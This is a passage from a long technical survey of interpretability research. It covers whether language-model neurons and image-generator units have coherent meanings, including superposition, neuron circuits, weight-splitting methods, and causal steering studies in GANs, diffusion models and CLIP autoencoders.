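Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel has a gate that is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the reverse of its output vector. Finding the sign of the activation requires running the model on some text, because the output weights alone do not determine it. An existing automated description of the neuron's activating inputs did not mention John.

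A vocabulary projection also skips the layers between the neuron and the output. This is a reasonable shortcut near the end of the model, but an early neuron may work mainly by activating later ones. Shone and Dunlap therefore used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool from Anthropic for reading the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages Jacobians over many token positions. Some positions contribute very noisy values, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the readings by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. The J-lens depends on the text used to compute the average, so its readings are not based on weights alone.

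### Superposition

A name for an output vector is useful only if the vector has a coherent meaning. The superposition hypothesis, if true, is a reason to doubt that it does. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, with the combinations nearly at right angles to one another.

Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

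$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can measure how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the two neurons' values with the concept's direction. When only concept 1 is present, the results for concepts 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −½ and −½. Replacing negative numbers with zero then gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the results are ½, ½ and −1, so both concepts appear at half their true strength. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

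The first neuron in this example takes part in all three concepts. The assignment is also arbitrary, because swapping the concepts among the directions works equally well. If language models are organized this way, researchers can learn little about how concepts are related from the fact that they share a neuron, and they need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts before naming them.

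Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways in which polysemantic neurons can arise. In one, the network has no more concepts than neurons but stores them along rotated axes. Two neurons that encode a rectangle's width and height are both polysemantic to someone who thinks in terms of size and aspect ratio.

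Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues call the evidence for superposition in neural networks ample. Several works from late 2026 dispute how far it applies to neurons.

### The 2026 case for neurons

#### Cammarata's essay

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. One is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

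The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. If a shortage of neurons had made the layer hard to read, a model of the same size should still have had the problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had several for particular kinds of car.

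The essay estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, a 2023 study of a small one-layer model gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. The models, the tools and the idea of what counts as one job have all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

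Much of the disagreement depends on which uses of a neuron count as related. Cammarata explains most remaining polysemanticity by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that grow out of old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history connects these uses, but a person who saw only the first and last would probably call them unrelated. A poor tool can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. One tool used only the preceding text, so some activations of a neuron for the Titanic seemed out of place until someone noticed that the next word was "boat".

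#### Modes and tests of descriptions

Tigges and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in more detail. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs (the experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

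They then studied neurons through "subcircuits". For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result, then grouped activations with similar subcircuits into modes. Two activations on very different texts can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with overwhelmingly more effect than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.

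Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. This matters because a clustering method can divide almost any activity into a few groups, so finding a few modes would mean little if random directions had equally distinct ones.

AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons after experimenting on them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage activates the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
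- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations. It repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- A language model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative because random text is an easy comparison. The description "references to coffee" would also do well on this test for the "coff" latent. The simulation is more demanding because its score depends on whether the description predicts activations well enough to preserve the model's behavior, but it covers only strong activations. The third test shows that the description includes something that activates the neuron, but not that it includes everything that does.

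#### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a behavior. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The researchers estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates, and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

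$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and "none" means every neuron is set to its average value. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.2 for "none" and 3.8 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 3.6/3.8 ≈ 0.95. The researchers also checked that removing the circuit destroyed the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests, and circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of SAE latents.

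The result depended on measuring neurons in the middle of the MLP. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons together, were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from other directions.

Rotating a network's neurons changes what it computes, unlike rotating a VAE's normally distributed code. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated into its scaled sum and difference, (0, 1.41), the function leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). This is a reason to expect that neurons are a natural unit to study, although it doesn't guarantee that each one has a simple meaning.

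A circuit of 200 neurons is small, but its neurons may not all have a clear interpretation. Another of their tasks, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, comes closer to a reading of individual units. Small sets of neurons represented particular steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. However, these readings apply to sets of neurons rather than single ones, and finding the sets required running the model.

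#### What neurons add

Shone and Dunlap address three objections to neurons. They answer the first, that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, with the estimate of about 1% or less for two unrelated concepts at once. This estimate doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Because the neuron has only one output vector, it never adds both concepts at once, but no single name covers both. A reading should therefore specify the sign.

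Another objection is that layers may represent concepts differently, which would make neurons hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

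In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such readings are useful. They chose neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything new. The neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results give the readings practical support, but a neuron can be useful for detection or steering even if its name doesn't fully describe what it does.

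### Replies to the case

#### Facts, computations and dimensions

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, agrees that many neurons are more readable than people thought but doubts that neurons are enough to understand language models. One reason is that the models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, so there would not be enough neurons if each had only one job.

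Combinations of neurons might answer this objection. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a model could recall many facts by combining neurons for broader concepts, which is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's result about facts. But then a combination's meaning would matter as much as any single neuron's. Heimersheim expects the computation to be spread across neurons in any case.

Heimersheim also criticizes Cammarata's experiments in which a layer was retrained with as few as ten neurons. Superposition needs many dimensions, so its absence in such a small layer is weak evidence about large models. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of around 1/√d. This is about 0.32 with ten neurons but only 0.016 with 4,096, so concepts interfere much less in the larger space.

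It also matters where in the model superposition is supposed to occur. Heimersheim distinguishes storing many concepts in a shared space from computing more functions than there are neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like the first in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression more and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, a neuron could have a clear role even though it reads from and writes to a space that many concepts share.

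#### Larger models need more neurons per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the required share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

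| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These counts limit how much of the model's behavior on a token can be explained by reading one neuron. They don't test whether a neuron has one meaning, since all 286,000 might be easy to name.

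The count also depends on which neurons it includes. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left alone another expert that is always on. inneratom-ai found that when that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all active neurons together reduces the required share to 12%.

#### The text and the router

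Weights don't depend on the input text, but most of the 2026 evidence does, because the modes, the accuracy of descriptions and the 1% estimate all come from running models on chosen inputs. The earlier objection from testingthewaters therefore applies here too, since a neuron that serves one function in ordinary text might serve another in nonsense or malicious prompts. Heimersheim likewise warns that explanations based on top-activating examples can be plausible but incomplete.

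In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent order came from the sorting. It is unknown whether this holds for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its routing depends much less on the token.

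### Splitting one neuron's weights

If a neuron's weights combine several meanings, it may be possible to separate them without going back to text. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method for this called ROTATE. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a vector raises the scores of 10 tokens out of 10,000 by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the kurtosis is about 998. A high value means the vector affects a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all. In two language models, neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept tended to have high kurtosis, with medians at the 90th and 95th percentiles of random neurons from the same layers.

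For a weight vector w, ROTATE repeats three steps:

1. Look for a rotated vector v whose token scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from w.
2. Record v as a "vocabulary channel".
3. Hide the tokens that stand out in v, so that the next search has to find something else.

ROTATE's logic is similar to that of independent component analysis, which uses non-Gaussian structure to choose among rotations. But ROTATE searches for this structure across the vocabulary instead of across many observations.

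Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds on each weight vector for 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama 3.1 and two in Gemma-2. They then tested whether text that fits a channel's description activates the neuron more than other text. Depending on the layer, 46–71% of the channels passed, compared with 33–49% for SAE latents chosen to match the neuron's weights and 17–25% for a random baseline.

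They also removed channels from the incoming gate weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing other channels changed it little. This result is partly built into the test, because the researchers matched each input to the channel with the largest dot product, and that channel usually contributes a lot to the activation.

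For outgoing weights, the model turned a neuron's output vector into words before and after a channel was removed. Removing the channel made words associated with it 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made those words somewhat more frequent on average.

This suggests that an output vector can contain several separable groups of tokens, and the neuron adds all of them whenever it is active. This can be consistent with the finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. The 50 channels do not represent 50 separate concepts, because the method runs for a fixed number of rounds and hides earlier tokens to force new results. Several channels may also be related, for instance as parts of one broader topic. A single name could then still fit the neuron if it were broad enough to cover them.

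ROTATE finds channels from weights alone, but the researchers used activating text to help name them. They then combined the names into separate descriptions of each neuron's positive and negative activations. In 63–69% of comparisons on moderately strong activations in Llama 3.1, a language-model judge preferred these descriptions to the best ones based on activating examples. On the strongest activations, ROTATE's descriptions nearly tied with ones that combined activating examples and vocabulary projections.

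## Evidence from changing one unit in an image generator

Researchers learn what a unit in an image generator does to the picture by changing the unit's value and comparing the images. The unit's weights alone rarely show this, because later layers can amplify or cancel what the unit adds.

### How to test a unit by changing it

Suppose someone suspects that a unit controls smiling. A careful test has five steps:

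1. Draw a random code, generate an image and record the unit's value.
2. Change this value by a chosen amount and keep the rest of the code the same, including any random noise that the generator adds in its layers.
3. Generate the image again.
4. Measure smiling in both images, along with as many other attributes as possible.
5. Repeat this for many codes, and compare the average changes with those from a control, such as changing random units.

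Only one value differs at the start, so any difference between the two images must come from it.

The measurements usually come from classifiers, which are networks trained on labelled photographs to score an image for attributes such as smiling or gray hair. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, turned such scores into a measure of side effects called Attribute Dependency. They adjust each edit until the score of the target attribute t has changed by a set amount, so that they compare methods at equal strength. They then average the changes in the k other attributes:

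$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{\Delta l_i}{\sigma_i}\right]$$

Here Δl<sub>i</sub> is the change in the score for attribute i, and σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation of that score over many generated images. A second version, max-AD, uses the largest change instead of the average.

The two versions can give different impressions of the same edit. Suppose that adding gray hair also raises the age score by 0.6 standard deviations and the glasses score by 0.3, and leaves 28 other attributes unchanged. The mean change is only 0.9/30 = 0.03 standard deviations, which suggests that the edit affects almost nothing else, but the maximum is 0.6.

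Classifiers also make mistakes. Lipstick and gender are correlated in the training photographs, so a lipstick classifier may give a man wearing lipstick a score that means "no lipstick". Wu and colleagues found that changes in a score matched the visible changes better than the score itself did. The scores also shifted slightly when images differed only in the fine texture of the hair and background, so the researchers included a control group with no edit.

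### Switching units off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of test to GANs that generate scenes such as kitchens, churches and conference rooms. A unit in their study is one channel of a layer, with a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. It can therefore be active where a tree will appear and inactive elsewhere.

The researchers first looked for units that match objects. A segmentation network labelled every pixel of the generated images with an object such as "table" or "sofa". For each unit, they marked the region where its activation exceeded a threshold and compared it with the region each object covered. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit is active on 30% of the pixels, tables cover 25%, and the two overlap on 14%,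 the IoU is 14/(30 + 25 − 14) ≈ 0.34.

The areas in this example are invented, but 0.34 is the actual score of a unit that matched tables in a generator of dining rooms. The tables differed in color, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not simply matching one of these properties. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, one layer had 65 units that matched sofas.

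A match is evidence of association. To test for control, Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to their average value in places where the object appears. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network then finds:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers searched for effective groups. They gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1, adjusted the strengths to increase the effect while keeping the strengths small overall, and selected the 20 strongest units. The results therefore apply to groups of 20 units and do not show that any unit has the same effect alone.

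Switching off a group of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which group was chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, though, and in some scenes the generator replaced them with similar objects, such as paintings. The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene requires it, as a conference room requires chairs.

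Switching units on also had different effects in different places. The same 20 door units, set to the same values, produced doors that matched the size, material and orientation of the building, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The researchers traced the change through the network and found that it had larger effects on later layers near buildings than near trees and sky. The name "door units" is therefore reasonable only if it is understood to mean that they produce doors where the surroundings allow one.

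In the same study, people looked at the ten images that most activated each unit and picked out 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

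### How far an edit can reach

If a unit fails to change an attribute, it may be the wrong unit, or the generator may be unable to make the change. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied the limits of such edits. They used directions in the code instead of single units, and trained each direction w to imitate a simple edit, such as zooming in:

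$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z + \alpha w),\, \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\big]$$

G(z) is the image the generator makes from the code z, and α is the strength of the edit. The loss 𝓛 measures the difference between the steered image and a copy of G(z) edited with ordinary image processing. The training needs no labels because a program can zoom, shift or recolor any image.

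The generator was BigGAN, trained on 1,000 categories of photographs. Steering worked up to a point, after which the image either stopped changing or became unrealistic. For example, a Persian cat grew as the researchers zoomed in, but only to a certain size.

The same direction also had different effects on different categories. A color direction turned red sports cars blue but could not recolor fire engines, and a redness direction worked on jellyfish but not on goldfinches. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that this was because sports cars have many colors in the training data, while nearly all fire engines are red.

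To test this, they took 100 categories and measured how much each property varied in the training photographs. They then steered every category equally far in both directions and measured the distance between the two resulting averages. Photographs of laptops show them at many sizes, for example, and zooming changed the size of laptops a lot. Robins vary less in size, and zooming changed them less. Across categories, the correlations between variety in the data and the reach of the edit were:

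| Property | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 |
| Size (zoom) | 0.37 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 |

These correlations are clearly above zero but moderate. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship with variety accounts for about 35% of the differences between categories for brightness and 8% for horizontal position. An experiment on handwritten digits gives stronger evidence that the data matter. When the researchers added shifted, zoomed and rotated copies to the training images, steering worked over a wider range. The training data do not set an absolute limit, though, since another generator, StyleGAN, could produce green faces.

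These results mean that if a "color" unit fails to recolor fire engines, that is weak evidence against its name. The test should include objects whose color varies, such as sports cars, though success on those does not guarantee that the unit can recolor everything.

### When "age" adds glasses

A successful edit can also change something else in the image. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that control five attributes of generated faces: pose, smiling, age, gender and glasses. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers and took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. A linear classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the codes of the two groups. The direction n, perpendicular to this boundary, is the direction for the attribute.

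Moving the codes of StyleGAN faces along the age direction made the people look older but also gave them glasses, probably because older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs. A direction fitted to separate old from young faces can then pick up glasses too, much as the latent variables in Träuble and colleagues' experiments mixed factors that varied together.

A simple model shows how the correlation ends up in the directions. Suppose that the score of each attribute is proportional to nᵀz, where n has length 1 and the entries of z are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between the scores for age and glasses is then

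$$\rho = n_{\text{age}}^{\top} n_{\text{glasses}},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The scores are independent only if the directions are at right angles. This suggests a remedy, which is to subtract from the age direction its projection onto the glasses direction:

$$n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{age}} - \left(n_{\text{age}}^{\top} n_{\text{glasses}}\right) n_{\text{glasses}}$$

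If the cosine is 0.6, for example, a step of length 1 along the age direction also moves the code 0.6 along the glasses direction. With the new direction, this movement is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The new direction also ages the face less, because the movement along the original age direction falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The edit therefore needs a multiplier about 1.6 times as large to age the face equally.

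With this subtraction, Shen and colleagues could age faces while adding glasses much less often. In a second generator, Progressive GAN, aging had made faces look more male, and subtracting the gender direction reduced this effect too.

#### What the subtraction leaves

StyleGAN has a second code, w, which a small network computes from z before the image layers use it. The five directions in w were already almost at right angles, so the method had hardly anything to subtract. Yet an edit that raised the age score by 0.54 still raised the glasses score by 0.20. Right angles guarantee independent scores only if the codes are normally distributed and the scores change linearly, and w may not meet either condition.

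Side effects can also depend on which of two attributes one edits. In Progressive GAN, aging a face barely changed the score for glasses, but adding glasses raised the score for age considerably. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't account for this difference.

The method also requires someone to list the attributes to protect. When the researchers changed gender while holding glasses and age fixed, the hair in one image blended into the background because the calculation did not protect the background. More generally, moving a code far from the boundary produces a face that no longer looks like the same person, although random codes almost never lie that far out.

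### Single channels that control a face

Each of InterFaceGAN's directions mixes many latent variables, but Wu and colleagues found single units with narrow effects at a later stage of the same family of generators. In StyleGAN2, each layer turns the code w into one number per channel, which sets how strongly that channel varies. The face generator has 6,048 such numbers for the channels from which it builds the image, and another 3,040 that affect only the conversion to colors.

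To find channels with local effects, the researchers calculated how much each part of the image would respond to a small change in each channel. They compared these response maps with a segmentation of the face into regions such as hair, mouth and ears. A channel counted as local if the same region matched best in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region. By this rule, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) were local in the face model, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms. In the face model, separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring.

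A local channel doesn't necessarily have a nameable effect. The researchers looked at the 20 most local channels for each region and judged 19 of the eyebrow channels meaningful, but only 6 of the eye channels. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

They also started with 26 attributes, such as smiling and gray hair, and searched for channels that controlled them. For each attribute, they collected 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it and ranked the channels by how far, and how consistently, their values in those faces differed from the average. They then steered with the top 30 and checked the results by eye. For 16 attributes, including smiling, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. The top-ranked channel did so for 14 of those 16, so ranking channels by their association with an attribute was a good way to find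 controls here.

The researchers' list of channels shows that a channel's name can depend heavily on which attribute someone searches for. The same channel comes first for both "black hair" and "blond hair". Someone who searched only for blond hair might call it the blond unit, but "hair darkness" fits both results better. "Bangs" has eight channels. They say that each controls a different hairstyle, so "the bangs unit" would be too broad a name for any of them.

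No single channel cleanly controlled "young", but separate channels controlled wrinkles, gray hair and glasses. If age in these images consists of several visible changes, a control for age has to change several things. Whether changing glasses counts as a failure of the age direction then depends on whether the person editing considers glasses part of looking old.

The search can also miss units. It found no control for arched or bushy eyebrows, although the search for local channels had found one for each. A check by eye also depends on what the viewer notices. In measured comparisons for gender, gray hair and lipstick, single channels had a lower Attribute Dependency than InterFaceGAN's directions, so their side effects were smaller, though not necessarily absent.

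### Do people agree on the names?

Different people may describe the same change in different ways. For each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues asked five to nine people to describe what the images that most activated the unit had in common. For 201 units (39%), at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

The automatic method also gave a confident label to 154 of the 201 units, and 104 of these labels exactly matched the word people had chosen. Many others differed only slightly, such as "curtain" instead of "window". In a second round, people rejected five of the automatic labels. People had named one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, while the automatic label, based on 1,000 images, was "ceiling". The people agreed with one another, but they had all seen the same unrepresentative examples. The segmentation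 network was wrong about a unit that drew white stripes along the top and bottom of the picture, because it had no label for them.

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) showed each person one image before and after a step along a direction in latent space and asked them to describe the main changes in their own words. The images showed cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor marketplaces. A single step often produced several changes, such as snow, darker clouds and a colder look. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct terms, about half of which appeared only once.

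To measure agreement, the researchers collected ten descriptions for each of 600 directions. They had chosen these directions to change as little as possible in a given layer of the generator, in the hope that the effects would be easier to describe. They compared them with random directions using two scores:

| Directions | Shared wording (BLEU) | Similar meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for small, specific changes | 7.17 | 0.393 |
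| Random | 8.86 | 0.375 |

People's descriptions of the chosen directions shared fewer words than their descriptions of random directions, but were slightly closer in meaning. Agreement between observers is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special, because people can also agree about what a random direction did to a particular picture.

A harder test is whether a name still works on new images. Schwettmann and colleagues used linear regression to give each word a direction, so that the directions of the words in a description add up roughly to the direction described. They then showed people a new image with four edited versions and asked which edit matched a word such as "snow". Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 66% of the time on new images of the same kind of scene, but only 39% of the time when the word's direction came from a different kind of scene.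 A name that fits a direction in kitchens may therefore not fit it in lake scenes.

Among the most common words, people recognized attributes such as "blue" 79% of the time, objects 64% of the time, and geometric terms such as "angle" 47% of the time. But people only had to choose which of four changes fit best, so a direction could pass the test while also changing several other things.

### Diffusion models and units with assigned concepts

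Diffusion models complicate the test because they run the same denoising network many times for each image. A unit takes a new value at every step, and a change at an early step alters the input to all later ones. An experimenter therefore has to choose which unit to change and when to change it. Kong and colleagues trained separate SAEs on three stages of Stable Diffusion's denoising.

Another approach is to assign the meaning of a unit in advance. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, trained GANs, VAEs and diffusion models with a layer that must predict listed concepts, such as "smiling", from labelled images. For each concept the layer computes a probability p and two vectors, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence, and passes on their mixture:

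$$v = p\, v_{\text{present}} + (1 - p)\, v_{\text{absent}}$$

Steering means replacing p with a chosen value. Eight concepts can't describe a whole face, so the layer also has an extra part for everything else.

Their method requires training the generator from scratch. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues instead leave an existing generator unchanged and insert a small autoencoder between two of its layers. The encoder turns the activations into scores for the listed concepts plus 40 unlabelled numbers, and the decoder turns these back into activations. Each yes-or-no concept has two scores, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling", and the intervention swaps them.

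#### Concept accuracy and steerability

The two main results for this method measure different things:

- *Concept accuracy* is how often the encoder's concept scores agree with separate classifiers that look at the finished image. It measures association.
- *Steerability* here means the success rate of interventions. The researchers collect codes whose images lack a concept, switch the concept on, and count how often the classifier then finds it. It measures control.

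For an ordinary GAN trained on small CelebA faces, with eight concepts, concept accuracy was 86.6% and steerability was 47.3%. Results for other models differed mainly in steerability:

| Generator and images | Concept accuracy | Steerability, scores swapped | Steerability, activations optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, small faces | 86.6% | 47.3% | 61.1% |
| Diffusion model, small faces | 85.0% | 23.7% | 38.1% |
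| StyleGAN2, larger faces | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |
| Diffusion model, larger faces | 89.8% | 23.5% | 50.5% |
| StyleGAN2, birds | 81.3% | 10.5% | 65.1% |

The two percentages have different baselines. If about half of the images have each concept, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Doing nothing gives a steerability of 0%, because every image in that test lacks the concept at first. An accuracy of 86.6% is about 73% of the way from 50% to 100%, and 73% is a fairer figure to compare with the steerability of 47.3%. The gap is still large, and it is wider for the diffusion models.

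The gap means that a unit can indicate a concept well without controlling it well, even when the unit's designers chose the concept. This is more striking because the autoencoder was trained for steering, with a loss that penalized it whenever swapping two scores failed to produce the intended change in the image.

One possible cause is leakage, which Ismail and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. The unlabelled numbers may also carry information about smiling, and the decoder may rely on them instead of the named score. The encoder would then predict smiles accurately, but changing its score would have little effect. The results do not show how much of the gap comes from leakage.

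The last column of the table suggests that the generator can often make the change. For that column, Kulkarni and colleagues bypassed the decoder and searched for a small adjustment to the generator's activations that made the encoder predict the desired concept. In every row, this worked more often than swapping the scores. However, the search adjusts many activations at once and starts over for each image, so its success is not evidence that a single named unit controls the concept.

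Classifier errors don't explain the gap either. In StyleGAN2, the encoder's predictions of gender matched the classifier's on all the images in a user study and matched people's judgments on 94%. But when the researchers switched the concept to "female", the classifier labeled only 17% of the edited images as female, and people labeled 18% that way. Smiling was much easier to control, with a success rate of 66% according to the classifier and 77% according to people. An average over eight concepts can hide such differences, so a claim about one unit should be based on the result for that unit.

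Steerability also ignores side effects. If switching on "smiling" replaced every face with the same smiling stranger, the score would be 100%.

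## Surveys that compare describing units with steering them

Raising a unit that responds clearly to coffee can make the model write about coffee, as happened with one of the coffee latents that Ronge and colleagues examined. A few examples can't show how often this happens, so researchers score many units twice, once for how well a description fits the unit's inputs and once for how well the unit steers the output.

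### Two scores for 65,536 latents

Kulkarni and colleagues presented such a survey at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2026. Their SAE has 65,536 latents and rewrites one layer of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text fits an image. Each latent gets a label and a description score in three steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the encoder and record the latent's activation on each.
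2. For each of 1,197 visual concepts, use CLIP to measure how well the concept's name fits each image.
3. Label the latent with the concept whose values best match the latent's activations across all the images. The strength of this match is the description score.

The steering score comes from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using the encoder's output. The researchers gave it a blank white image and asked it to say in one word what the image showed. They set one latent to a high fixed value throughout the image and compared the answer with the latent's label, using a text embedding that places similar meanings close together. A latent labelled "bread" made the model answer "bread", while one labelled "race" made it answer "truth".

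The researchers counted a score as high if it was above the average for all latents:

| | Low steering score | High steering score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low description score | 36.3% | 25.0% | 61.3% |
| High description score | 19.9% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| Total | 56.1% | 43.9% | 100% |

The description and steering scores are both high for 18.8% of the latents, slightly more than the 17.0% expected if the scores were independent (0.387 × 0.439). Among latents with a high description score, 49% also steer well, compared with 41% of the rest, a correlation of only about 0.08. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a latent will steer towards what it describes.

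The cut-offs affect the sizes of the groups but not this conclusion. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in the *Appendix* to the paper, also tried a lower steering cut-off, the average score of the encoder's own neurons (0.173 instead of 0.232). They repeated the survey with another image encoder, DINOv2, and with UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP's encoding of a picture. The last column here is the share we would expect from independent scores:

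| Test | High on both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 18.8% | 17.0% |
| The same, lower steering cut-off | 29.1% | 28.1% |
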